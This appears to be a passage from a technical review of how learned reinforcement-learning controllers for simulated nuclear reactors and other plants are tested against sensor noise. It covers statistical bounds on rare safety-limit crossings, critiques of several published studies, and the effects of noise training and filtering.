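where t is 2.8 for five runs and falls to 1.96 for very many. In the car test, the change in error at σ = 0.01 is −0.006 ± 0.010 metres. Sabaa and Emam suggest that training on noise explains this slight improvement, but the interval includes zero, so it may be chance. At σ = 0.02 the change is 0.055 ± 0.038 metres. They describe performance as unchanged up to this level, but the interval suggests a small, real loss for this network.

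When two controllers face the same noise sequences, the tester should compute the difference in each pair of runs and apply the formula to those differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is an alternative that ranks the differences by size and does not assume that they are Gaussian. Sabaa and Emam used it on 30 shared starting conditions, where their network had an average error of 0.387 metres and a predictive controller had 0.520 metres. If the two were equally good, a difference this consistent would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But those runs contained no sensor noise, and the noise test covered only the network, so it remains unknown which controller is more accurate with noisy sensors.

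For limit crossings, the informative pairs of runs are those in which only one controller crossed. On a larger grid with 118 nodes, Chertkov found that equal sharing crossed the limit in 63 of 192 runs (32.8%) and LQR in 56 (29.2%). If LQR prevented seven crossings and caused none, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 2%. If it prevented 20 and caused 13, the probability would be about 30%. Both cases give the same totals, so the results should include the number of pairs in which only one controller crossed.

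### What zero violations prove

If a controller crosses the limit with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no crossing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a crossing | Crossing probability could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

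One noise test on a simulated microreactor was repeated 50 times, which is plenty for estimating an average error but weak evidence of safety. Sabaa and Emam list zero failures in 30 runs among their main results, which is consistent with a true failure rate of almost one in ten. Two simpler controllers failed in five and four of the same 30 runs, so there is some evidence that the network fails less often than they do, but not that it fails rarely. None of Chaudhary and colleagues' 100,000 flights missed Mars, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.003%.

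Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no crossings. If one run has a crossing, it takes about 4,700. Even 0.1% may be too high for a plant. If each run represents one day, that rate means an average of more than one crossing every three years.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulated errors resemble the real ones. Fifty runs with the same noise sequence and starting state provide no more evidence than one run.

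### Estimating rare violations with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes the dangerous errors more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a reactor crosses its limit only if the sensor's offset, which the test program draws once per run from a Gaussian distribution, exceeds four standard deviations. The probability is about 0.003%, and ordinary simulation would need some 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. The tester can instead draw offsets from a distribution centred on four standard deviations, so that half the runs cross. Each crossing then counts with a weight equal to the offset's true probability density divided by the density used in the test:

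weight = exp(8 − 4b),

where b is the offset in standard deviations. The average of these weights over all runs, with zero for runs that do not cross, estimates the true probability. About 450 runs give the same 10% precision.

The saving depends on knowing which errors are dangerous. With fresh noise at every step, the weight becomes a product of many factors, and a few runs can end up with nearly all of it. Testers monitor this through the effective sample size,

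(Σ weight)²/Σ weight².

Chertkov used importance sampling to calculate a lower bound on the grid's cost. In the hardest case, his first sampling scheme had an effective sample size of about 1% of the runs. A better scheme reached 2.9%, so 2,048 runs were equivalent to only about 59. He warns that the calculation cannot account for important runs that the sampling missed. In a version that treated a crossing as a final failure, the effective sample size fell from 93% of the runs to almost zero as the starting angle rose from 77° to 80°, so the method broke down close to the limit.

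Another method, splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. A tester starts 1,000 runs and stops each one if its margin falls below, say, 8 percentage points. If 10% of the runs reach that level, the tester copies their states until there are 1,000 runs again, then continues each copy with fresh noise towards a smaller margin. If five stages lead to the limit and each has a 10% success rate, the crossing probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. This takes 5,000 partial runs, while 5,000 ordinary runs would produce only 0.05 crossings on average.

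In splitting, each copy of a simulation run has to include the controller's memory and the state of any filter. Because the copies share a past, the estimate is less precise than one from independent runs. Splitting works well when the danger builds up from fast noise. If the danger comes from an offset fixed at the start, importance sampling is the better choice, because every copy would inherit the same offset.

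A mathematical bound could avoid the sampling problem. Chertkov describes a function of the system's state that is at least 1 at the limit, is never negative, and on average never increases as the system evolves. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the crossing probability. He has not constructed such a function for his grid, and a learned controller would probably make it harder to construct.

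### What a noise test should report

At a minimum, a noise test of a learned controller should report:

1. The error of every controller at every noise level, including zero, in physical units. Readers can then calculate increases and ratios themselves, and the Rhine test's two answers are both visible.
2. The control effort at the same levels, since it can rise by 29% while the tracking score worsens by about a tenth.
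3. A requirement chosen before the test, the highest noise level that met it and the lowest that failed, alongside the noise of the real sensors. This would have exposed the gap in the car test.
4. The number of runs that crossed each safety limit, the total number of runs and the upper confidence bound, with early endings listed separately. "No failures" without a number of runs could mean almost anything.
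5. The smallest margins, both on average and in the worst 5% of runs, because controllers C and D would change places between the two.
6. The number of trained networks and the number of noise sequences, with a separate spread for each.
7. The paired difference between controllers with its confidence interval and, for crossings, the number of runs in which only one of them crossed.

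## What have noise tests of learned plant controllers found?

Tunkle and colleagues ran the most direct noise test of learned reactor controllers. They added random noise to the power readings of a simulated microreactor and found that the learned controllers followed demand more closely than a PID controller and moved the control drums less. But their PID controller was unusually sensitive to noise, for reasons that have little to do with PID control in general. Other researchers have tested learned controllers on several kinds of simulated reactor, though often with error-free readings.

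### The simulated microreactor

The Holos-Quad design produces 22 megawatts of heat and fits in a 40-foot shipping container. Its eight drums control the power in normal operation, and separate rods shut the reactor down in an emergency. Tunkle and colleagues simulate the reactor with a point kinetics model, which treats the whole core as a single point and so cannot represent one side running hotter than the other. The model includes six groups of delayed-neutron sources, the temperatures of the fuel, the graphite and the helium coolant, and the concentration of xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and builds up or decays over hours.

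Turning a drum changes the core's reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. If θ is the drum's angle, with 0° fully inward and 180° fully outward, the drum adds

ρ(θ) = (ρmax/2)·(1 − cos θ),

where ρmax is the reactivity gained over the full half-turn. The effect of one more degree is proportional to sin θ. A degree of rotation therefore does twice as much at 90° as at 30°, and almost nothing near either end.

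The controller sets a drum speed of up to 0.5° per second once a second. PID uses only the measured power and the power demanded for the next second. The learned controllers also receive the previous power measurement and the drum angle. They have no internal memory, so their only power history is that one earlier measurement.

Tunkle and colleagues ran the noise test on two learned controllers. One is a single network that sets the same speed for all eight drums. The multi-agent version runs eight copies of one network, each of which controls one drum and receives only that drum's angle. They left out two other versions, in which one network chose eight separate speeds, because these turned some drums in opposition to others.

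During training, the reward for each second was 2 minus the power error in percentage points, so the network earned the most by following demand closely. An episode ended if the error exceeded 5 points. Every training episode used the same 200-second profile, in which demand falls from 100% to 55% and then rises to 80%. Tunkle and colleagues also tuned the PID gains on this profile, by minimising the total error. Neither the training nor the tuning included sensor noise.

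These demand changes are very fast. They total 70 percentage points in 200 seconds, an average of at least 21 points per minute, whereas *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* describes ramps of 9% to 15% per minute as fast load-following. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp corners in their profiles may be unrealistic.

### Results without noise

The tests used three profiles other than the training profile. The test profile lasts 200 seconds and has steeper ramps than the training profile. The low-power profile goes down to 30% power, and the long profile runs for 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of full power.

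| Profile | PID | Single network | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.37% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| Low-power | 0.60% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Long | 0.0064% | 0.26% | 0.19% |

On the test profile, the single network's error was less than half of PID's, with almost the same drum movement. The multi-agent version did slightly worse than PID. On the long profile, the single network's average error was about 40 times PID's, and the multi-agent version's was about 30 times PID's.

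PID did this without an integral term, since the tuning had set Ki to zero. A controller without that term often leaves a lasting error, but here the command sets the drums' speed instead of their position, so a small constant error keeps the drums turning until it disappears. A neural network doesn't necessarily have this property. The learned controllers had trained on 200-second episodes, which are too short for xenon to matter much, and they only partly corrected for its effect on the long profile. PID still had the largest momentary error of the long run, presumably at one of the sharp ramps.

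The long profile is the more relevant of the two for a plant that spends most of the day at steady power. Tunkle and colleagues judge an average error of 0.26% to be acceptable, and it may be, but a lasting offset is a different problem from a brief error at a corner of the profile. They also take the offset as a sign that the network does not directly minimise the error signal, which they say raises concerns about explaining what the network does.

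A cumulative error score can mislead when a run ends early. On the long profile, one of the excluded versions had a cumulative error of 1,058 %-seconds, compared with 5,237 for the single network, but its mean error was 0.68%, more than twice the single network's. Dividing its cumulative error by its mean error gives a run length of only about 1,550 of the 20,000 seconds.

### Results with noise

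Tunkle and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the measured power, with standard deviations from 0% to 5% of full power, and ran each controller 50 times at each level. They added no noise to the drum angle. They describe 5%, or 1.1 megawatts, as a conservatively high level that is unlikely in practice. Random variation in one-minute data from the MIT reactor was at most about 0.5%, so the lowest tenth of the tested range may be the most relevant.

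Plots of average cumulative error and control effort against noise level show that both learned controllers quickly outperformed PID as noise increased, with lower errors and less drum movement. The plots come without a table of values, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was at 0.5% or 1% noise.

The multi-agent result is better evidence that a learned controller lost less performance to noise than PID did. That controller's error was slightly higher than PID's on clean signals but lower on noisy ones, so noise must have increased it by less. The single network's error was already 0.22 percentage points lower than PID's without noise, so it could have stayed lower even if noise increased it by more.

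The University of Michigan reports that reinforcement learning kept errors lower than PID "at up to 150% lower control costs". This can't be literally true, because a 150% reduction would make the total drum movement negative. It probably means that PID moved the drums up to 2.5 times as much, so the learned controllers would have moved them up to 60% less, which is still a large reduction in the drum motors' work.

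### Why PID moved the drums so much

The tuning gave PID a proportional gain of 0.078 and a derivative gain of 0.3. To estimate what noise does to this controller, assume that the gains convert percentage points of power into degrees per second, and that the program calculates the derivative from the last two readings. If n[k] is the noise in the reading at second k, the noise contributes

−0.078·n[k] − 0.3·(n[k] − n[k−1]) = −0.378·n[k] + 0.3·n[k−1]

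to the commanded speed. For white noise with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of this contribution is

σ·√(0.378² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.48σ.

At 1% noise, the command therefore fluctuates by about 0.48° per second, nearly the drums' speed limit of 0.5° per second, even if the reactor is steady and on target.

The next table shows the same calculation for other noise levels. It includes only the direct effect of noise on a steady reactor, not the further commands that follow when the drums disturb the power.

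| Noise level | Fluctuation of the command | Time at the speed limit | Travel per drum in 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.24°/s | 4% | 38° |
| 1% | 0.48°/s | 30% | 62° |
| 2% | 0.97°/s | 60% | 80° |
| 5% | 2.41°/s | 84% | 92° |

On the clean test profile, PID's reported control effort was 92°. This appears to be the total for all eight drums, because one of the excluded controllers had an effort of 228° on the same profile and a single drum cannot turn more than 100° in 200 seconds. If so, each drum turned about 11.5° in the entire clean run, and noise of only 0.5% would make it travel more than three times as far. If the gains refer to a fraction of the maximum speed instead of degrees per second, the fluctuations in the table would be half as large, but the drums would still move a great deal.

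Nearly all of this fluctuation comes from the derivative term. Without it, the command would fluctuate by only 0.078° per second at 1% noise, about a sixth as much. The derivative term improves tracking on clean signals because it reacts as soon as power starts to deviate from demand. But with noisy readings one second apart, it mostly reacts to the difference between two random errors.

The speed limit makes this worse. A reading that is 1 point too high makes the derivative term turn the drums inward by 0.3°, and when the error disappears a second later, the term turns them back by the same amount. These movements cancel if the drums complete them, but when the limit cuts some of them short, they no longer cancel fully and the drums begin to wander. The proportional term eventually corrects the wandering, but only after the power has moved away from its target.

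Two learned controllers tolerated noise better than a PID controller that Tunkle and colleagues had tuned for perfect readings and left unfiltered. An engineer who expected 1% noise would almost certainly choose different gains or smooth the reading before taking its derivative. The researchers note that practical controllers usually receive filtered measurements, and they suggest testing common filters next. How the learned controllers would compare with a PID controller tuned for noisy readings is still unknown.

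The comparison was fair in one respect, since the learned controllers had not trained on noisy readings either. They also received the previous reading, so they could have learned to respond to the rate of change as strongly as PID did, but apparently they did not. This might be a general tendency of this training method or just luck with these two networks.

### The drum angle

Tunkle and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers did better because they received the drum angle. One way this could help is that the effect of the next degree of rotation on the core depends on the angle. A network that receives the angle can learn to turn the drums further when sin θ is small and less when it is large, while a PID controller responds the same way at every angle.

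The drum angle could also substitute for the power reading. Every training episode started from the same steady state and followed the same demand, so a particular angle usually went with a particular power. The network could have learned to turn the drums to the angle that normally matches the demanded power and to give the noisy power reading little weight, which would make it robust to noise in that reading.

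Reliance on the drum angle would also explain the lasting error on the long profile. As xenon builds up or decays, the same angle produces a different power, so a controller that relies on the angle will settle slightly off target. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is correct, relying on the angle makes the controller more robust to noise but less accurate over long periods.

Three additional runs could help to separate these explanations:

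- PID with its command divided by sin θ, except near the ends of the drum's range. This would give PID the first benefit of knowing the angle.
- A network trained without the angle. If it lost its advantage under noise, the angle was important.
- The original network with a constant error in the angle reading. If the power moved far off target, the network was using the angle as a substitute for the power.

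Tunkle and colleagues offer another explanation for the multi-agent version. The training algorithm makes each copy try slightly random actions, so each copy learned to control its drum while the other seven moved unpredictably. They suggest that these movements acted as a kind of noise and made the controller more robust. This is plausible, but random drum movements are process noise, not measurement noise, and training with one may not prepare a controller for the other.

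### How the noisy runs were scored

The scores may also include the noise itself. Tunkle and colleagues calculate the tracking error from what they define as the measured power. They say that the noise test keeps the true and measured power separate, but not which one they used for the scores. If they used the measured power, the scores include the floor of about 0.80σ per step.

This would not explain why PID did worse, because the floor is the same for every controller. But at a noise level of 2%, the floor would be about 319 %-seconds, far above the noise-free scores of 74 for PID and 30 for the single network. An engineer could not then tell from the plotted errors how far the reactor's power actually moved.

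The results are also harder to interpret because the simulator stops any run in which the power exceeds 110%. If this rule applies to the measured power, noise can end a run even when the reactor is steady. At full power with 5% noise, each second's reading has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 110%, so there is a 37% chance that the run ends within 20 seconds. If the rule applies to the true power, an early ending means that the reactor did exceed 110%. In either case, a shorter run has less time to accumulate error. Tunkle and colleagues do not report how many runs ended early or how high the true power went, so the test provides little evidence about safety.

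The 50 repetitions varied only the noise. Tunkle and colleagues tested the best version of each kind of network they found during training. Training could be unpredictable, and one of the excluded controllers needed several attempts before it learned to get through the episode.

The noise also had no persistent bias, and Tunkle and colleagues list biased measurements as another subject for future work. Whether the networks would handle a bias better than PID depends on how much they rely on the drum angle.

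They also caution that the model has no spatial detail, that the controllers depend on readings exactly one second apart, and that the tests include no accidents. They treat PID as a reference point and expect model predictive control to outperform it. They say they left predictive control out because it would be too slow for a reactor model with complex spatial behaviour. But this experiment used a simple model with no spatial behaviour, so a predictive controller might have been practical.

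PID controllers with fixed gains are a common baseline. According to the short survey in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, several studies report that reinforcement learning controllers for reactors track better than these PID controllers. Fixed gains are a particular handicap on a reactor with control drums, because the effect of each degree of rotation changes with the drum's angle.

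### A stuck signal during startup

In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested a signal that repeatedly got stuck, rather than random noise. They used an IAEA training simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor with an electrical output of 45 megawatts. If-then rules carried out most of the startup, such as withdrawing the control rods and connecting the generator. A learned controller handled one continuous task, diluting the boron in the coolant, which raises the power because boron absorbs neutrons.

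A program draws the recent history of four signals as coloured images. The signals are power, boron concentration, total reactivity and startup rate (how fast the power is multiplying). A convolutional network, a type commonly used for pictures, extracts features from the images, and the learned controller then either waits or takes one of a few fixed dilution steps. One wrong value changes only a small part of an image, so Lee and Kim expected it to have less influence on the decision than if the controller acted on single readings alone.

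They compared this controller with two others on clean signals, in the task of raising the power to 8% and holding it there. One was a plain network that received the signals as numbers and was trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The other was a single rule that diluted the boron whenever the total reactivity fell below a threshold.

| Controller | Time to reach 8% power | Behaviour afterwards |
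|---|---|---|
| Single rule | 9,809 s | Overshot and did not settle |
| Plain network | 12,161 s | Oscillated and did not settle |
| Trend-image network | 12,837 s | Stayed within ±1% |

Lee and Kim then made the reactivity signal stick periodically. The trend-image controller responded slightly later than before, but its power and boron curves barely changed shape. Under the single rule, both curves visibly departed from normal. Lee and Kim describe the learned controller's result as graceful degradation, not immunity.

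This is encouraging, but the baseline was easy to beat because the rule depends entirely on the one signal that Lee and Kim corrupted. The rule keeps diluting if that signal sticks below the threshold and stops if it sticks above. The learned controller still had three good signals. A rule that also checked the power, or ignored a reactivity value that had not changed for several minutes, might have coped as well.

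Lee and Kim left the plain network out of the fault test because it had not settled when the signals were clean. They kept the single rule in, although it had not settled either. The plain network was the only other learned controller, and so the most useful comparison. Without it, the test can't show whether the robustness came from the trend images, having four signals, or something else in the training. The clean runs do suggest that the images helped the controller settle.

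The delay may also matter more than the comparison implies. When Lee and Kim shifted the faulty run in time so that its peaks lined up with those of the normal run, the two agreed closely. This shows that the pattern persisted, but it removes the timing error from the comparison. A late dilution may only delay the increase while the power is rising slowly, but a late decision to stop diluting could let the power go too high.

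In a real plant, the four signals would fail less independently, because instruments calculate reactivity from the same neutron signal that provides the power and the startup rate. If a neutron channel froze, all three of those trends could be wrong, leaving only the boron concentration. A test of that fault would be harder and more realistic.

The startup rate stayed below its safety limit of 0.5 decades per minute throughout the normal run of almost eight hours. Lee and Kim do not report the rate for the run with the stuck signal, or how many times they repeated that run.

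### Robustness tests with exact readings

Some studies describe a learned controller as robust after testing it against changes in the plant, but without error in the sensor readings. Chen and Ray, for example, trained a network to move the control rods of a simulated boiling-water reactor. They compared it with an H-infinity controller, a conventional design that limits how strongly disturbances can affect the plant.

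The tests used different values of the coefficient that determines whether the reactor is stable, oscillates or behaves chaotically. After a 1% change in the power target, the learned controller settled in about 0.38 seconds at every value tested. The H-infinity controller took 0.41 seconds when the reactor was stable and up to 9.7 seconds otherwise. After a sudden change in reactivity, the learned controller settled in about 0.16 seconds, while the H-infinity controller took between 6 and 12 seconds.

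These differences are large, although all the coefficients in the test were inside the range the network had trained on. But Chen and Ray did not add measurement noise. Their simulated detector has a lag of 0.1 seconds and is otherwise exact. They mention noise only when discussing a future experiment on a real reactor.

There is reason to expect noise to be a problem, because the controller acts every 0.01 seconds and its nine inputs include the change between the last two readings and the change in that change. Even a sudden 1% jump in true power would raise the reading by only about 0.1% in the first 0.01 seconds, because the detector lags. If the electronics after the detector add white noise of 0.1%, the difference between two readings has noise of about 0.14%, and the second difference has noise of about 0.24%. The noise in both inputs would then be larger than the effect of the jump.

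How much this would move the rods depends on the weight the network gives to those inputs, which Chen and Ray do not report. Their reward does little to encourage caution, since it weights the deviation in power by 10 and the speed of the rods by 0.01. A network trained this way on exact readings may well respond sharply to small changes in them. Running the same trained network with 0.1% noise would be an easy way to measure the effect.

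In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained a network to imitate a predictive controller that decides when to add or dilute boron in a pressurised-water reactor. The main safety requirement is a limit on the axial offset, the difference in power between the upper and lower parts of the core. They tested four versions of the network in 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs and added no measurement error in the main comparison.

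Even with exact readings, between 2.2% and 7.8% of runs broke the safety requirement. The version that copied the expert's commands most accurately failed in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one failed in 2.2%. Average accuracy was therefore a poor guide to safety even without noise. A network whose commands change little under noise may still exceed its limits.

Beja-Battais and colleagues recommend using the network to supply a first guess, which the predictive controller then improves until it meets the limits. Used this way, three of the four versions met the limits in every run and the fourth in 99.6%, and the calculation took about 15% less time than with the predictive controller alone. This looks like the safest way to use such a network, but the predictive controller still checks its plan against the state it receives. If the sensors report the wrong axial offset, a plan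 that meets the limit in the calculation may break it in the reactor.

A noise test of this design would also need to include an estimator for the iodine and xenon concentrations in six layers of the core. The network takes these concentrations as inputs, but plant instruments do not measure them directly. The reactor model in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), a closely related paper, includes the same quantities. A plant computer would have to estimate them from the history of the power, so an error in the power reading would affect the estimates for hours. Adding independent noise to each input would leave out this link between the errors.

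*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* adds a learned network to a PID controller for the outlet temperature of a steam generator. Its fault tests affected only the network's output signal, not the sensors. A wrong temperature reading would be a harder test because it could cause errors in both the PID controller and the network at once.

### Evidence from real machines

Learned systems have also run on real machines, with whatever errors their sensors had. Tunkle and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention a system trained on historical data and installed at four coal-fired power plants to improve combustion. In fusion research, a learned controller has run on the EXL-50U tokamak to control vertical position.

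Testing on a real machine exposes a controller to combinations of noise, bias and delay that a simulation may leave out. But the tester can't switch off the sensor errors to measure nominal performance, so a good result shows only that the controller can work with those sensors in their present condition.

The table below brings together the simulated reactor tests. "Not tested" means that the experiment did not include measurement error.

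| Plant | Error injected | Baseline | Clean result | Result with the error | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microreactor, single network (Tunkle and colleagues) | White noise on power, 0–5% | Unfiltered PID, tuned without noise | Mean error 0.15%; PID 0.37% | Lower error and less drum movement than PID; curves only | No limit crossings or peak power reported |
| Microreactor, multi-agent (Tunkle and colleagues) | Same | Same | Mean error 0.39%; PID 0.37% | Lower error and less drum movement than PID; curves only | No limit crossings or peak power reported |
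| Small pressurised-water reactor, startup (Lee and Kim) | Reactivity signal sticks periodically | One if-then rule | Held 8% power within ±1%; rule did not settle | Slight delay; rule left its normal course | Startup rate within its limit when clean; no figure with the fault |
| Boiling-water reactor (Chen and Ray) | None | H-infinity | Settled in about 0.38 s; baseline 0.41–9.7 s | Not tested | Not tested |
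| Pressurised-water reactor, boron control (Beja-Battais and colleagues) | None in the main comparison | The predictive controller it imitates | Cost 7–15% above the baseline | Not tested | Limits met in 92.2–97.8% of clean runs |

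## Does training on noisy signals or filtering them help?

Training on noisy signals and filtering them can both help, but not reliably. Noise in training makes a controller respond less strongly to each reading, which suits some plants better than others. It can also stop the network from learning the task properly. A filter removes fast noise but delays the signal. No published test seems to compare networks trained with and without sensor noise on a fission reactor or process plant, so the evidence comes from other machines.

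### What noise in training changes

In a noiseless simulator, a reading of +1 always means that the power is 1 percentage point above target. With noise, the same reading can also occur when the true deviation is +0.3 or −0.2. A network that sees only this reading must respond to all these cases the same way, so training pushes it toward the action with the best average result.

In the single-variable loop, this action can be calculated. If the true deviation and the noise are Gaussian with standard deviations s and σ, the average true deviation behind a reading y is

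y·s²/(s² + σ²).

Suppose real deviations and sensor noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations s and σ. Given a measured deviation y, the expected real deviation is s²y/(s² + σ²). If s is half of σ, the best response is to correct a fifth of the measured deviation. Training on noise therefore lowers the controller's gain by an amount that depends on the noise level, and the controller then corrects real changes more slowly.

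### The training-by-test grid

Researchers can isolate the effect of training noise by training networks at several noise levels and testing each one at every level. The table shows the ideal result for the single-variable loop, using the best gain for each training level in place of a trained network. A random disturbance with standard deviation w moves the power at every step, and each cell gives the standard deviation of the true power as a multiple of w.

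| Training noise | Test noise 0 | Test noise w | Test noise 4w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4.12 |
| w | 1.08 | 1.27 | 2.89 |
| 4w | 1.60 | 1.63 | 2.13 |

Each controller is the best of the three at the noise level it was designed for. Training with moderate noise worsens performance on clean signals by 8%, and training with heavy noise worsens it by 60%.

Each row shows how one controller degrades across test levels, while each column shows how much training noise helps at one test level. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing differently trained controllers does not measure how a fixed controller degrades. With real networks, each row also needs several training runs.

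### Why published results disagree

Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, ran such a grid for a simulated flow past a cylinder. The controller reads 12 pressure sensors and operates two jets to reduce drag. They trained 20 controllers at each noise level. Training noise made little difference, and the controllers trained without it were slightly more robust overall, which surprised the researchers.

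One controller trained on clean readings reduced drag by 18.4% without noise, and still reduced it by 17.8% when the noise was more than five times as large as the variation in the pressure signal. Paris and colleagues suggest that the errors were independent and that feedback corrected each bad action at the next step.

Another possible reason is that the flow itself filters out much of the jitter from white noise, which leaves less for training to improve. In their analysis, the flow responds mainly to forcing that takes at least 27 control steps to complete a cycle, and much of the jitter is faster than that. A slow thermal process might behave similarly, although the jitter would still wear out its valves.

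In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) found that training on noisy signals clearly helped simulated walking robots. When they added noise to one sensor, the performance of a network trained on clean signals fell rapidly. A network trained with noise on that sensor had learned to ignore the sensor and performed much better. But the robots could move well without this sensor, so the experiment doesn't show that noise training helps a controller use a noisy signal it needs.

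Similarly, a reactor controller trained with noise only on the power reading might come to rely on the drum angle, which could cause a lasting power error.

In *CINOC* (Zanotta, Roy Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), moderate training noise improved results even when the test had no noise. Many actuators sharing one network steered a simulated reaction-diffusion process, in which a substance spreads and multiplies. In tests with up to 100 actuators, more than in training, the network trained without noise overcorrected because the actuators reacted to disturbances caused by their neighbours. Extra actuators raise the total gain of the loop, so a network with a lower gain could probably tolerate more of them before overcorrecting. The improvement would then come from lower gain rather than better handling of sensor errors.

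Glossop's cart-and-pole benchmark gave the opposite result. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports that controllers trained with sensor noise did worse at every test level than those trained without it. This could not happen in the ideal grid, where training at the test level always gives the best result. The noise probably kept the training algorithm from finding the best rule.

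Bordne and Biedenkapp examined this problem on three simulated walking and running tasks, with five training runs per setting. Even mild sensor noise strongly impaired learning on the two harder tasks. Some loss was unavoidable because noisy readings contain less information. But resetting the network's weights every 200,000 steps recovered part of the lost performance, and the relative advantage of resets grew with the noise. Part of the loss therefore came from the learning process, in which a network can gradually lose its ability to learn from new data. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instability in the algorithm's estimates of future reward.

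Adding noise only after the network has learned the basic task may limit this damage. Sabaa and Emam list sensor noise of 0.02 in the fourth of five training phases for their electric car. The car tracked well with noise up to that level and poorly at 0.05, which fits the idea that training protects a controller only up to about the noise level used in training. But they did not run the noise test on a network trained without noise, which might have failed at the same point.

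They did have a suitable network from a separate comparison with equal training time. It was trained only on an early, noise-free phase and had a clean tracking error of 0.332 metres, compared with 0.379 metres for the full schedule. Noise training might have caused the higher error, but the difference is not much larger than the spread between training runs, and the full schedule also rewarded saving energy.

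The closest examples to power plants come from fusion. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller for a tokamak in San Diego with Gaussian noise on the magnetic sensors and coil currents. The controller is less precise in conditions outside the range covered in training. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) sets a separate noise level for each type of sensor, such as 100 amperes for coil currents, and hides some of the magnetic sensors from the network during training. These design choices are sensible, but measuring their benefit would require a comparison with networks trained on exact readings.

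### Low-pass filters and delay

A first-order low-pass filter combines each new reading with the previous filtered value:

f[k] = (1 − α)·f[k−1] + α·y[k],

where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α smooths more. For white noise, the filter reduces the variance from σ² to

σ²·α/(2 − α).

When the true value climbs steadily, the filtered value runs (1 − α)/α steps behind.

Suppose a reactor's power reading arrives once a second with 1% noise, and α is 0.2. The filter cuts the noise to 0.33% and adds a 4-second lag. If power rises by 0.35 percentage points per second, the average rate of change in the microreactor's training profile, the filtered reading is 1.4 points too low, which is more than the noise the filter removed. Passing the demand signal through the same filter prevents a false tracking error during the ramp, but the controller still responds late to real errors.

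The next table shows the filter's effect in the single-variable loop without disturbances. The last column gives the number of steps until a sudden deviation stays below 10% of its starting size.

| Controller | Plant deviation | Actuator movement per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, no filter | 1σ | 1.41σ | 1 |
| Gain 1, filter with α = 0.2 | 0.73σ | 0.34σ | 21 |
| Gain 0.2, no filter | 0.33σ | 0.21σ | 11 |

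The filter greatly reduces actuator movement, but its delay makes the loop overshoot by nearly half the original deviation and then oscillate. Lowering the gain works better on every measure because this plant already adds up past corrections, which smooths the noise. Filtering is more useful when the controller has a derivative term, which amplifies fast noise.

In a plant that is unstable without control, the delay can make the loop impossible to stabilise. Suppose any deviation grows by 20% per step unless the controller corrects it:

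x[k+1] = 1.2·x[k] + u[k].

Without a filter, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps this loop stable. Adding a filter gives the loop two growth factors (the roots of its characteristic equation), and both must be smaller than 1 in size for stability. Their product is 1.2·(1 − α) at any gain. At α = 0.2 the product is 0.96, so stability is still possible. At α = 0.1 it is 1.08, so at least one factor exceeds 1 in size and no gain can stabilise the loop.

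The vertical position of an elongated tokamak plasma is unstable in this way. Power reactors normally have temperature feedback that opposes a rise in power, so slow oscillation is the more likely problem there.

### Kalman filters, memory and smooth actions

In the single-variable loop, a Kalman filter computes its estimate in two steps:

prediction = previous estimate + effect of the last action

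estimate = prediction + L·(reading − prediction).

The engineer calculates L from the sizes of the noise and the disturbances. The low-pass filter has the same form, but its prediction is the old filtered value. This prediction leaves out the effect of the controller's own action, so the filter takes several steps to register it.

Other methods leave the smoothing to the network. They differ in what they assume about the noise:

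| Method | Assumption | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Noise changes faster than the plant | Slow noise passes through, and real changes arrive late |
| Kalman filter | In the standard form, white noise of known size and a correct plant model | A wrong noise level or actuator strength distorts the estimate |
| Last few readings | Training noise has the same correlation as real noise | Noise that outlasts the window looks like a real change |
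| Recurrent network | Same, but without a fixed window | Training is harder |
| Penalty on abrupt actions | Large, quick movements are seldom needed | The response to real changes may be too weak |

The trend-image controller for reactor startup uses a history of measurements, though Lee and Kim tested it with a stuck signal instead of noise.

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of memory in a simulated robot hand that fits objects together. With the same amount of training, a recurrent network did better than a network that received the last eight steps of readings and actions. The advantage may depend on the task and the training time.

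In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) compared a recurrent network with an ordinary one in a task where a cart balances a pole. On clean signals, the ordinary network scored nearly 500 and the recurrent network scored 229 points less. At the highest noise level, the recurrent network scored 132 points more. This evidence is weak because it comes from a bachelor's thesis that used short training runs and gives two different values for its training noise. The recurrent network may simply have needed more training.

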